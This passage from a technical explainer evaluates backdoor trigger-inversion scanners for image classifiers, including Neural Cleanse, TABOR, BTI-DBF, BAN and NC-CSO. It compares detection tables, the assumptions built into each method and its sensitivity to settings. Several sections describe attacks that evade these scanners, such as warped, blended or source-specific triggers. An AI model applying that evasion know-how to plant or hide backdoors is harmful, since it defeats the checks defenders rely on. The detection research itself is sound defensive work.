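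The 2020 paper compares Neural Cleanse, NC++ and the full 2020 version of TABOR. NC++ is the paper's name for the Neural Cleanse search combined with TABOR's new score. In each of the last three columns below, the first number is how many models the scanner flagged for only the infected label. The second is how many it flagged for both the infected label and at least one clean label.

| Dataset | Mask F1, Neural Cleanse | Mask F1, TABOR | Neural Cleanse | NC++ | TABOR |
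|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.584 | 0.680 | 16 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| GTSRB | 0.447 | 0.638 | 1 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 15 / 5 |
| ImageNet | 0.110 | 0.424 | 2 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 16 / 4 |
| LFW | 0.186 | 0.259 | 16 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| YouTube Face | 0.172 | 0.272 | 3 / 12 | 17 / 1 | 18 / 2 |
| All 100 models | | | 38 / 16 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 11 |

Neural Cleanse did worst on GTSRB and ImageNet. On GTSRB, it classified 14 of the 20 backdoored models as clean, and in another it flagged only a label that the attacker hadn't targeted. On ImageNet, it classified 18 of the 20 as clean.

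The results on clean models are less certain. According to the 2020 paper, NC++ and TABOR raised no false alarms on the five clean models, while Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged the ones trained on GTSRB and ImageNet. But the results table in *TABOR* (2019) counts the clean ImageNet model as a success for Neural Cleanse. Five models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. TABOR wrongly flagged a clean label in 11% of the backdoored models, and if it did so equally often in clean models, it would still have a 56% chance of flagging none of the five.

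Both methods also flagged only the correct label in each of two models infected by the Trojan Attack, although neither reproduced the trigger well. Guo and colleagues also tested one deeper network on GTSRB and one on ImageNet. In the 2019 paper, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors, though it had missed the same two triggers in the shallower networks. The 2020 paper instead reports that the results on the deep and shallow networks agreed.

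### How well did the masks match?

The mask F1 measures how well the inverted mask *m* overlaps the planted mask *m*ₜ. It combines precision, the share of the inverted mask that lies on the planted trigger, with recall, the share of the planted trigger that the inverted mask covers:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\lVert m\odot m_t\rVert_1}{\lVert m\rVert_1},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\lVert m\odot m_t\rVert_1}{\lVert m_t\rVert_1},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

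An F1 of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Colour doesn't count.

The F1 is a fair measure for a defender who wants to see what the attacker planted, but it penalizes Neural Cleanse for looking for the smallest patch that works. In one ImageNet model whose trigger was a 20 × 20 black square, Neural Cleanse found a patch of about 27 pixels, all inside the attacker's 400. The shortcut argument predicts this result, but the patch's precision of 1.000 and recall of 0.068 give an F1 of only 0.126. Neural Cleanse still missed this backdoor, presumably because the patches for some clean labels were about as small. In three other ImageNet models, its patch didn't overlap the planted trigger at all.

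TABOR's averages also hide a lot of variation. In the 2019 ImageNet tests, its F1 ranged from 0.018 to 0.963.

The F1 values in the 2020 paper may not come from the 2020 version of the method. TABOR's averages for GTSRB and ImageNet, 0.638 and 0.424, are the averages of the 40 individual results in the 2019 paper, even though the penalties changed between the two papers. The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues reused the old measurements. One of the 2019 paper's results for Neural Cleanse also contains an error. The paper lists an F1 of 0.616, but the precision and recall it reports give an F1 of about 0.06.

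### Where did the improvement come from?

NC++ uses the same inverted triggers as Neural Cleanse, so any difference between their results comes from the score. Replacing the score raised the number of models in which exactly the right label was flagged from 38 to 81, and adding TABOR's search raised it to 89. By this count, the score accounted for 43 of the 51 additional successes, and the new penalty contributed little.

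The search looks more useful if extra flags don't matter. The scanner flagged the infected label, with or without others, in 54 models before the changes, 82 with the new score, and 100 with the full method. TABOR's search helped find 18 more backdoors, but the number of models with a wrongly flagged label rose from one to 11. Guo and colleagues consider this a good trade because missing a backdoor is worse than repairing a label unnecessarily. The trade only helps a defender who plans to repair the model, as with the false flags in the first Neural Cleanse tests.

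The comparison doesn't show which part of the score helped. Computing the score requires a pruned mask, so NC++ presumably also prunes the Neural Cleanse triggers. The gain could come from pruning, the attack success rate, the logarithm or some combination. Guo and colleagues left a detailed test of the individual penalties to future work. They also didn't test the 2019 and 2020 versions against each other, so there is no evidence on whether the three penalties they dropped had any effect.

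They also repaired the models by unlearning. On GTSRB, the average attack success rate after repair was 75.5% with Neural Cleanse and 1.5% with TABOR, a difference they attribute partly to TABOR's more accurate triggers. But these averages include models that were left unrepaired because the scanner missed the infected label. Neural Cleanse missed it in 15 of the 20 GTSRB models, enough to account for about 75 of the 75.5 percentage points. The repair results on this dataset therefore mostly reflect the detection results.

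### How fair was the comparison?

When Guo and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, it did much worse than in the original tests. Wang and colleagues had used it to detect white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels on GTSRB. Guo and colleagues used white squares from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 on the same dataset, and Neural Cleanse missed nine out of ten.

Some of this gap may reflect real weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. Qiu and colleagues, who had no stake in TABOR, also found that it often failed on new models. But the search results depend on how people run it, and researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than a competing one. The choice of target label could also matter. The 2019 tests used a single target label for all 20 backdoored GTSRB models and a single one for all 20 ImageNet models. If either label was unusually hard to reach in a clean model, its mask could stay large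 enough in the backdoored models for Neural Cleanse to miss many of the 20.

Comparing NC++ with TABOR avoids some of these problems because both use the new score, but the result still depends on how well Guo and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search. If they ran it badly, the benefit of TABOR's search is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

Guo and colleagues also found the 2020 version of TABOR two to three times slower than Neural Cleanse at reconstructing triggers. UsmannK reported that *TABOR*, a partial reimplementation of the 2019 version, took about four hours to run the original paper's 500 epochs. The project's planned results table was still missing.

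## What other constraints on the trigger have been tried since TABOR?

TABOR mainly tried to make masks smaller and more compact. Later methods also deal with faint masks, searches that get stuck, and patches that work only because they look a bit like the target class. They either add a term to the objective or represent the trigger differently. Most also change something else, such as the rule for flagging a model, so a better detection rate doesn't always mean that the new constraint helped.

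### Triggers in one piece

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, penalize masks made of several separate pieces, or connected components. They base the penalty on persistence, a quantity from topology that measures how distinct each piece is. A simple count of the pieces would have no useful gradient because it changes in whole steps.

The mask can be pictured as a landscape, with the mask values as heights, under water that slowly drains away. Each peak emerges as an island. When the water falls to the level of the pass between two islands, they join, and the island with the lower peak stops counting as separate. Its persistence is how far the water fell between its emergence and the join. In a row of mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, the island that emerges at 0.6 joins its taller neighbour when the water reaches 0.2, so its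 persistence is 0.4. The one that emerges at 0.3 joins at 0.1, so its persistence is 0.2.

The topological loss adds up the squared persistence of every island *p* except the most persistent one, *p*\*:

$$L_{\text{topo}}(m)=\sum_{p\,\neq\,p^*}(\text{birth}_p-\text{death}_p)^2$$

For the row above, this is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The gradient lowers the small peaks and raises the passes beside them, so a stray piece either sinks or merges with the main one.

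Any solid shape in one piece, such as a 4 × 4 square, has a topological loss of 0, whereas TABOR's smoothness penalty grows with every edge. Separating the square into 16 isolated pixels raises the topological loss to 15. Like TABOR's penalty, this loss does little to suppress faint pixels, and 160 isolated pixels with a mask value of 0.1 produce a loss of only about 1.6. Hu and colleagues handle faint pixels with a separate regularizer *R*(*m*), which adds the average mask value to the horizontal and vertical spread of the mask.

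The full objective for an image *x* is

$$f_{c^*}(x')+\lambda_1 L_{\text{div}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{topo}}+R(m)$$

where *f*<sub>c\*</sub>(*x′*) is the probability that the stamped image keeps its original label. Neural Cleanse pushes images towards a chosen label, but this search only pushes an image away from its own. That saves running one search per label, at the risk of ending up at whichever label is closest instead of the attacker's. Hu and colleagues therefore produce three candidate triggers for each image, and use a diversity loss to keep the candidates apart:

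$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{j<i}\lVert m\odot\Delta-m_j\odot\Delta_j\rVert_2$$

Here *i* is the current candidate trigger and *j* runs over the earlier ones. The loss falls as the current trigger gets further from them.

Clean models also have plenty of small patches that change the label of one image, so Hu and colleagues don't rely on size alone. They describe each candidate trigger by how well it works, its size and position, and the number and size of its pieces. They then train a small neural network to use these descriptions to label a model clean or backdoored, using other models whose status is known.

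They report AUC, the probability that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On models with square triggers, their method had an AUC of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.91 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.57 and 0.75 for Neural Cleanse and 0.65 and 0.71 for TABOR.

Most of this advantage probably comes from the trained network. On the fourth round of TrojAI models, the full method had an AUC of 0.92 and Neural Cleanse had 0.58. When Hu and colleagues replaced the trained network with the usual MAD rule, their AUC fell to 0.63. Keeping the network but dropping the topological loss gave 0.89, and using one candidate instead of three gave 0.85. These two drops are not much larger than the variation between repeated tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that using labelled models explains part of their advantage, but they didn't train a network on Neural Cleanse's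 triggers, which would have been the fairest comparison.

The topological loss reduced the search for a reasonable trigger from 50 iterations to about 30. But the 0.63 is the relevant figure for a defender without a collection of labelled models.

### Changing pixels directly

Tao, Shen and colleagues, who showed that multiplying the mask by the pattern traps the search, removed both. They give each colour channel of each pixel two unrestricted variables, *p* for brightening and *n* for darkening:

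$$x'=\operatorname{clip}\big(x+255\,g(p)-255\,g(n)\big),\qquad g(u)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u)+1\big)$$

The function *g* takes values from 0 to 1, and clipping keeps the result within the valid range of 0 to 255. Since no variable multiplies another, a small mask value no longer delays the search for a useful colour.

With two variables, "no change" corresponds to the long flat tail of each curve, so a pixel can easily stay unchanged. A single variable could also cover both directions by adding 255 × tanh(*u*) to the pixel, but "no change" would then be at the steepest point of the curve, where even the smallest step in *u* would change the pixel.

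The penalty is

$$\alpha\sum_{\text{pixels}}\Big(\max_c\, g(p_c/10)+\max_c\, g(n_c/10)\Big)$$

where *c* is the colour channel and the search adjusts α according to the success rate. Taking the maximum over channels means that a pixel costs about the same whether one channel changes or all three do. Dividing by 10 stretches the curve. At *u* = −3, a pixel changes by less than one step out of 255, but the penalty still has over 90% of its greatest slope, so it keeps pushing the pixel towards no change. In Neural Cleanse, the penalty and the image use the same curve, so the pressure on a faint pixel fades along with the pixel.

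Because this method adds colour to the image instead of painting over it, the same change gives different results on different images, unless it is large enough to push the pixel values to their maximum or minimum. The method can therefore reproduce a white, black or pure yellow square exactly, but not a mid-grey one.

Tao, Shen and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse on eight pairs of classes in a clean ImageNet classifier. The Neural Cleanse triggers changed more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on 42% of new images on average. The triggers from their own method changed between 432 and 822 pixels, worked on 62%, and took about half as long to find. Most of the Neural Cleanse triggers also stopped working when the image was shrunk by 4% or rotated by two degrees.

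These triggers are much better, but they don't necessarily improve detection. The outlier test improves only if the infected label's trigger shrinks more than the clean labels' triggers, and the new search shrinks those too. On a clean model for house numbers, the average trigger size was 55 with Neural Cleanse and 33 with the new search.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Tao, Shen and colleagues scanned four published models with the WaNet backdoor, which slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. The anomaly index was between 1.03 and 1.74 with Neural Cleanse and between 2.25 and 3.15 with their search, so only their search exceeded the threshold of 2. All four models were backdoored, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) later ran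 both searches on their own WaNet models. Each search identified the target label in only 16% of 50 scans, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels.

Tao, Shen and colleagues also replaced the Neural Cleanse search in the scanner K-Arm with their own. K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by two percentage points, from close to 90%. K-Arm, introduced in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), spends most of its computing time on the labels whose triggers are shrinking fastest. In one of the paper's examples, the infected label still had a very large trigger after the first round. A scanner that kept only the labels with the smallest triggers early on, as the faster version of Neural Cleanse does, could have discarded it.

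### Setting aside the features of clean images

BTI-DBF, a method by Xu, Huang and colleagues, first uses the defender's clean images to find which internal features the network needs to classify them, then searches the remaining features for a trigger.

They split the network into an early part *a*, which turns an image into features, and a final part *b*, which turns features into probabilities. They then learn a mask *v* over the features, with values from 0 to 1:

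$$\min_v\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(y,\,b(a(x)\odot v)\big)-\ell\big(y,\,b(a(x)\odot(1-v))\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers from the features that the mask keeps. The second rewards wrong answers from the features it leaves out. A second network *G* then learns to alter images so that the kept features stay the same and the others change as much as possible:

$$\min_G\ \sum_x\Big[\lVert(a(x)-a(G(x)))\odot v\rVert-\lVert(a(x)-a(G(x)))\odot(1-v)\rVert\Big]$$

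subject to a limit on how far *G*(*x*) may differ from *x*. Neither step involves a target label. The defender runs the altered images through the model and takes the most common answer as the target. This takes about a minute on a CIFAR-10 model, under a third of the time that the fastest competing method needed.

Xu, Huang and colleagues scanned ten backdoored models for each of six attacks, five times each. Neural Cleanse identified the right target in every scan for three of the attacks, including BadNets. It was right in only 16% to 18% of scans for WaNet, for an attack that uses a different trigger for each image (IAD), and for one that reduces the number of colours (BppAttack). BTI-DBF was right in 98% to 100% of scans for those three. Without its feature mask, it fell to between 22% and 44% on them, and to 68% on BadNets. Since every model had a backdoor, the experiment tested only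 whether each method could identify the target label, not whether it could tell if a model had a backdoor.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits the size of the mask *v*, so it can become all ones. The mask then keeps every feature, and the features left out are all zeros. A classifier that receives only zeros can't do much better than guess, and guessing among ten labels gives a cross-entropy of about log 10, or 2.3. That loss satisfies the second term even though no backdoor was involved.

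Their measurements on a BadNets model fit this account. The mask was 98% full, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.17. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask lowered these to 28% and 0.26. The same penalty raised the number of BadNets models that BTI-DBF detected from 5 to 18 out of 20. For backdoors that blend a faint picture into the whole image, the number rose from 0 to 20.

A nearly full mask doesn't always prevent detection, though. For one IAD model, the mask was 96% full with or without the penalty, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.25, similar to the failed BadNets case. Even without the penalty, BTI-DBF detected 19 of the 20 IAD models.

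BAN, their own scanner, adds a test of the network's weights. It changes each weight by a small percentage, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored model, the misclassified images tend to get the target label. The comparison below also includes two methods for triggers that aren't patches. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents FeatureRE, which relies on internal features that all triggered images share. *UNICORN* (2023) searches several spaces besides the pixels. The table adds up the CIFAR-10 results for three network designs, with 20 models for each combination of design and attack type.

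| Scanner | Clean models flagged, of 60 | BadNets and blended backdoors flagged, of 120 | WaNet, IAD and BppAttack backdoors flagged, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 115 | 43 |
| TABOR | 0 | 115 | 38 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 94 | 117 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 104 | 139 |
| BTI-DBF with size penalty | 9 | 108 | 152 |
| BAN | 0 | 114 | 176 |

On simple triggers, none of the newer methods beat Neural Cleanse. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a BadNets trigger affects the internal features less than the more elaborate attacks do, so methods that look for a strong effect there can miss it. The newer methods are much better on the other three attacks, whose triggers are not fixed patches.

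### Steering away from the target class

BTI-DBF uses one feature mask for all labels, but the features that identify a dog differ from those that identify a truck. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), Yang, Miller and Kesidis use a separate mask for each label. They reason that the trigger search can use the ordinary features of the class for any label, but can also use the planted trigger if the label is infected. Penalizing the use of ordinary features should therefore hinder the search much more for clean labels than for infected ones.

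They show this exactly for a linear classifier, where the score of class *k* is a weighted sum *w*<sub>k</sub> · *y* of the features *y*. Under some standard training methods, the weights *w*<sub>k</sub> of a clean class are a combination of that class's training examples, so any *y* at right angles to all those examples scores 0. The weights of the target class also contain a multiple of a triggered example from some other class. The part of that example that isn't a combination of the clean examples still contributes to the score of such a *y*, so only the target class keeps a positive score.

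Deep networks aren't linear, so for these the method uses a penalty. For each label *t*, the defender learns a feature mask *v*<sub>t</sub> with the two-part loss from BTI-DBF, using only clean images of that class. The penalty for a stamped image *x′* is

$$C_t(x')=\operatorname*{mean}_{z\in D_t}\ \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(a(x'),\;v_t\odot a(z)\big)\Big)$$

where *D*<sub>t</sub> is the set of clean images of class *t*. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative values count as 0, since features that point away from the class do no harm. Adding this penalty to the Neural Cleanse objective, with a weight of 0.01, gives NC-CSO. A patch that looks like a small stop sign now carries a charge under the label "stop", so the search has to find some other way to reach that label.

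The formula for *v*<sub>t</sub> has no size penalty either, so these masks could also fill with ones. That would probably matter less here, because the search would then avoid anything that resembles the class, which is roughly the aim.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis made detection hard by using the lowest poisoning rate that still produced an effective backdoor. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, that rate was 0.1%, or 50 training images. Each percentage in the table is out of 50 scans, and a detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target.

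| Dataset | False alarms, Neural Cleanse → NC-CSO | BadNets detected | Blended trigger detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28 → 30 | 90 → 100 | 82 → 100 |
| GTSRB | 38 → 26 | 72 → 82 | 54 → 90 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 labels | 90 → 72 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

This is the cleanest of these comparisons because only the objective changed, and it shows a real gain in detection. But suppressing strong class features, which were thought to be an important cause of false alarms, made no difference to the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 and still left it at 72% on TinyImageNet. When Yang and his co-authors added the same penalty to MM-BD, which needs no patch, false alarms fell to 4%, 14% and 12%. This suggests that many of Neural Cleanse's false alarms come from its patch search or its MAD rule.

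An attacker could try to evade the method by using a trigger that looks like the target class. The paper tested this with dogs as the target, blending pieces of a dog's face into the training images. At the strongest setting, the triggered images were as similar to the dog class, by the cosine measure, as real dog images were. The MM-BD version still detected 90% of these backdoors. The paper didn't report this test for NC-CSO.

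In a more successful attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on some training images from classes it shouldn't affect and keeps their correct labels, which teaches the model to respond to the trigger only on the chosen source class. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the detection rate for single-source BadNets backdoors from 94% to 48% for Neural Cleanse and from 90% to 66% for NC-CSO.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a different kind of confusion, in which attackers hide the trigger among features of the source class, and an imprecise search recovers those features instead. Penalizing features of the target class wouldn't prevent that. (For language models, Li and colleagues combine the class penalty with a search that builds the trigger one word fragment at a time.)

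### Local and global triggers in CLIP

Some recent work applies trigger inversion to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. *InverTune* (2025) first uses a small adversarial patch to guess the target label, then searches for a mask and pattern for that label. According to the paper, the mask and pattern can also represent triggers spread over the whole image.

*GARD* (2026) tests InverTune's first step, picking the attack's target label, on a backdoor whose target was "banana". With the original local trigger, InverTune correctly picked "banana", which accounted for 76% of the model's predictions. The researchers then replaced the trigger with one spread over the whole image and kept everything else the same. The new backdoor worked 94% of the time, but InverTune picked "screen", which accounted for 73% of the predictions. The trigger search would therefore have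 used the wrong label, regardless of what its mask could represent.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) goes to the other extreme and drops the mask altogether. For each label *c*, it looks for a single change δ to add to every image, and maximizes the label's lead over its strongest competitor:

$$\max_\delta\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\lvert\delta\rvert\le\tfrac{4}{255}\ \text{for every pixel}$$

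Here *s*<sub>c</sub> is the similarity between the image and label *c*. Unlike cross-entropy, the lead doesn't flatten out as the attack nears success, and the defender can use unlabelled images that have nothing to do with the task. The size limit is almost the reverse of the L1 penalty, because it lets the search change every pixel, but only by an amount too small to see. The search therefore couldn't produce the white square from the first Neural Cleanse tests.

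### What each constraint assumes

*BEAGLE* (2023) used several attacks to show that an inversion method which works on one can fail on another. The reason is usually that each constraint contains a guess about the trigger:

| Constraint | What it assumes about the trigger | A trigger that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the mask | It overwrites few pixels, in the same place on every image | A faint reflection over the whole picture |
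| Topological loss | It is in one piece | Two stickers in opposite corners |
| Bounded change to each pixel | It changes few pixels, and pushes them to full brightness or darkness | A mid-grey square |
| Decoupled clean features | It works through features that clean images don't need | A trigger made of ordinary class features |
| Class subspace orthogonalization | Its features differ from those of the target class | A small picture of the target object |
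| Limit of 4/255 per pixel | It is nearly invisible everywhere | A white square |

A poor fit doesn't always mean a missed backdoor, as the dog faces showed. A defender can't impose all the constraints at once, because some contradict each other. Running several scanners would cover more kinds of trigger, but each additional scan is another chance to flag a clean model.

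## How much does the verdict depend on settings and chance?

Neural Cleanse can give different verdicts on the same model depending on its random start. Yang, Miller and Kesidis scanned ten clean CIFAR-10 models from five random starts each, and 14 of the 50 scans (28%) raised a false alarm. If the start made no difference, each model would have either five false alarms or none, and the total would be a multiple of five. At least one model therefore passed some scans and failed others. The same is true of their traffic-sign models, which had 19 false alarms in 50 scans.

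The verdict can vary by chance with the starting mask and pattern and with the choice and order of the images. The person running the scan also chooses λ, the learning rate, the number of iterations, the required success rate and the images. All of these affect the anomaly index by changing the mask norms, and only the threshold of 2 is applied to the index directly.

Multiplying every label's norm by the same factor doesn't change the index, because the distances from the median and the MAD scale by that factor too. A setting therefore affects the index only if it changes some labels' norms by a larger factor than others'.

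### One failed search

In the earlier ten-label example, a failed search for the label with the largest norm had no effect on the verdict, but a failed search for a label in the middle of the list can change it. Suppose the infected label has a norm of 45 and the nine clean labels have norms of 55, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 74, 78 and 85. Now suppose the search for the label with norm 65 gets stuck and returns 80 instead.

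| Result for the fifth label | Median | MAD | Cutoff | Index of the infected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 66.5 | 7 | 45.7 | 2.07 |
| 80 | 69 | 9 | 42.3 | 1.80 |
| Left out as a failure | 68 | 8 | 44.3 | 1.94 |

The infected label's trigger is the same in all three rows, but Neural Cleanse flags the label only in the first. A norm of 300 instead of 80 for the failed label would have given the same index, because the median and the MAD depend mostly on the order of the norms. Leaving out the failed label, as Xiang and colleagues did, doesn't restore the original verdict, so the defender has to repeat the search.

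A failed search on the infected label itself is more serious. That label's index was 5.25 with a norm of 12, but it drops to 1.98 if the search gets stuck at a norm of 46.

One remedy is to search from several starts and keep the smallest working mask for each label. No working mask can be smaller than the true minimum, so the smallest one found is the best estimate of it. Five starts take five times as long as one. Rejecting a model if any of five complete scans flags it would be a mistake, because a clean model would have five chances to be wrongly flagged.

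### λ, learning rate and iterations

A fixed λ can change the order of the norms as well as their size. The five-pixel toy model shows how, if its backdoored and clean versions stand for an infected label and a clean one. These are the norms that minimize the objective for three values of λ:

| λ | Infected label | Clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.77 | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0 |

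With a penalty weight of 0.0001, adding paint is barely penalized, so the search covers all five pixels for the clean label and keeps adding unnecessary paint for the infected one. The clean norm is then less than twice the infected norm. At 0.3, it is more than four times as large. At 4, the search removes all the paint from the clean label's patch, so the clean label has the smaller norm even though its empty patch does nothing.

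The original procedure avoids both extremes by adjusting λ during the search and saving only masks that reach 99% success. The first nonzero value of λ should therefore matter less than a fixed λ would, if the search runs long enough.

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the mask can shrink. At each step, Adam moves the unrestricted variable behind each mask value by roughly the learning rate. If these variables start at 0, every mask value starts at 0.5, and 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 can lower a variable to about −0.3 and its mask value to about 0.35. On a 32 × 32 image, no label's mask norm could then fall much below 363, even if its trigger was a single pixel. A learning rate of 0.1 removes this limit, but large steps can make the search jump past a good solution.

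Stopping early can also favour the wrong label. In a K-Arm example, Reese and colleagues report that the infected label's trigger started very large and stayed larger than many others until the fifth round. A scan that stopped after two rounds would have pointed to a clean label.

### The required success rate and the images

Lowering the required success rate allows smaller patches for every label, but patches for clean labels probably shrink more. The last few images to change are usually the ones furthest from the target class, and the search can now skip them. A planted trigger works on nearly all images, so the infected label's patch shrinks less. A very low requirement should therefore narrow the gap in patch size between infected and clean labels. A very high one could narrow it too, because the search would have to enlarge the infected label's patch to change the few images on which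 the trigger doesn't work.

Wang and colleagues found that detection was not sensitive to this threshold. This is plausible for moderate changes, because they shift most norms in the same direction.

Using fewer images can make the patch smaller, as lowering the required success rate can. If a patch must work on every image, the smallest patch for 1,000 images also works on any 100 of them, so the smallest patch for those 100 can't be larger. With a single image, the search only has to find an ordinary adversarial patch, which may be small for any label.

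A small sample also makes the success rate less certain. With 100 images, a patch meets a 99% requirement if it succeeds on 99 of them. That result would be compatible with a true rate of about 95% even if the patch had not been fitted to those images. Because the search fits the patch to them, the rate on new images can be much lower.

The source of the images seems to matter less, since Wang and colleagues got similar results with training and test images. But both sets came from the same dataset, and photographs that a defender collects may not match the training images as closely.

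### One name, several procedures

The simplified searches in *DF-LoGiT* and *Poison-then-Hide* differ from Wang's code in more than their fixed λ:

| | Wang's code | *DF-LoGiT* | *Poison-then-Hide* |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Starts at 0, then adjusts | Fixed at 0.01 | Fixed at 0.02 |
| Other penalties | None | None | Smoothness, weight 0.001 |
| Learning rate | Chosen by the user | 0.1 | 0.1 for the pattern, 0.05 for the mask |
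| Iterations per label | Until progress stops or the allotted steps run out | 300 | Up to 300 |
| Success requirement | 99% of images | None given | Stops at an average confidence of 0.99 |
| Labels searched | All, or a shortlist in the faster version | 100 of 1,000 | All |

An average confidence of 0.99 differs from a success rate of 99%. A patch that gives the target class a probability of 60% on every image has a success rate of 100% but an average confidence of only 0.6. An average confidence of 0.99 does guarantee a success rate of at least 98%, because the target's probability can't be above one half on an image not classified as the target.

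The values of λ are also hard to compare. In *DF-LoGiT*, the five masks ranked most suspicious covered 52.6% to 52.9% of the image and worked on at least 99.89% of inputs. On a 224 × 224 image, each would have a norm of about 26,400. With λ = 0.01, that would add about 264 to the objective, so the search would have very strongly favored smaller masks.

The masks may be large because the code averages the mask values instead of adding them up. In a search that started with every mask value at 0.5, the penalty would then be only about 0.005 and would do little to shrink the mask. The paper attributes the large masks to the kind of backdoor it tested, but such a weak penalty could produce them on any model. Scanning a clean copy of the model with the same settings would help to separate the two explanations. A λ of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the penalty is a sum or an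 average, because for images of this size the sum is 50,176 times the average.

*Poison-then-Hide* ranks labels by average mask value instead of mask norm. If the masks stay the same, this doesn't change the anomaly index, because averaging divides every norm by the same number.

The choice of labels is a bigger problem. *DF-LoGiT* always included the attacker's target among its 100 labels and selected the rest with a fixed random seed. This saves time in an experiment, but a defender who picked 100 of 1,000 labels at random would have a one in ten chance of including the target. The faster version of Neural Cleanse avoids this problem by ranking all the labels first.

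The same paper ran a version that limited the mask to 2% of the pixels. One label that was not the target got an anomaly score of 3.05, well above the usual threshold, although its patch worked on only 0.03% of images. Its mask covered 1.84% of the picture, and the median couldn't exceed 2%, so the two differed by at most 0.16% of the picture. The patches had all failed, and their sizes were so similar that this small difference counted as an outlier. Reporting the success rate beside each norm makes this kind of false alarm easy to spot.

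In the original code, λ always starts at 0, but the user still has to choose the value it takes when the penalty first switches on, as well as the learning rate and the number of steps.

### What the sensitivity tests cover

In *TABOR*, Guo and colleagues varied the settings of TABOR and Neural Cleanse on a traffic-sign model whose backdoor trigger was an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner. They tried all 64 combinations of two values for each of TABOR's six weights, and four values of λ in Neural Cleanse. They concluded that TABOR is robust to such changes, as long as each weight starts within a certain range.

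This supports a narrow claim because the test used one trigger on one small network. That network had a backdoor, so the test couldn't measure whether other settings would cause false alarms on a clean one. In the main experiments, Neural Cleanse missed a square trigger of the same size in the same place, even with settings that Guo and colleagues had selected by hand. A setting that works across many models would be more useful to a defender than evidence of stability on one.

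Qiu and colleagues varied the model being scanned but not the settings of Neural Cleanse. It gave wrong verdicts on most of their deeper networks, and the difference in anomaly index between clean and backdoored models shrank as the networks got deeper. The inverted triggers also looked less like the planted ones and more like the target class. They did test sensitivity to settings for a different scanner, MNTD, which learns to recognize backdoored models from thousands of examples. They considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three scanners they examined.

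With one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of network and dataset, it is hard to separate the effect of depth from chance failures of the search. The same pattern would appear if the search got stuck more often in deep networks or if the trigger were harder to represent in them. Repeating the scans from new starting points, with longer searches, would help distinguish these explanations.

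A more systematic approach is variance-based sensitivity analysis, which Reese and colleagues applied to some of the TrojAI detectors. It runs a detector many times with different settings and calculates how much of the variation in its output each setting explains. For a setting *X*<sub>i</sub> and an output *Y*, the share that the setting explains by itself is

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

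The numerator measures how much the output, averaged over all the other settings, changes with *X*<sub>i</sub>. If *X*<sub>i</sub> were the learning rate of Neural Cleanse and *Y* were the anomaly index, a ratio near 1 would mean that the learning rate explained nearly all the variation in the index.

The TrojAI analysis doesn't answer this question for trigger inversion on image classifiers. Its detailed tests covered backdoor detectors for models that find objects in images and models that inspect PDF files. Most of the settings it varied, such as the number and depth of trees, belonged to classifiers built from decision trees. Their effects don't show how λ or the search for a mask would affect a verdict.

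Reese and colleagues used 2,048 samples to study a single setting of one detector, and found the standard methods too demanding in many cases. Wang and colleagues needed 5.2 hours per scan for YouTube Face. At that rate, 2,048 scans would take about 444 days on one graphics card. A sensitivity analysis of Neural Cleanse would be more practical on a model with ten labels and small images.

In the end, the TrojAI team relied mostly on simpler measures, such as how much a detector's scores varied when its settings changed. The PDF detector's scores generally varied more on models it judged less accurately. If the same is true of trigger inversion, a verdict that changes with small adjustments to the settings deserves less trust than a stable one, though a stable verdict can still be wrong.

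Detection accuracy also varies with how the scanned model was trained. Across several rounds and many kinds of detector, Reese and colleagues found significant effects from the number of training epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. Accuracy also tended to be lower on models with few classes. These are correlations in a limited collection of models, but they are a reason not to assume that detector settings tuned on one training recipe will suit another.

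### Why some triggers are easier to find

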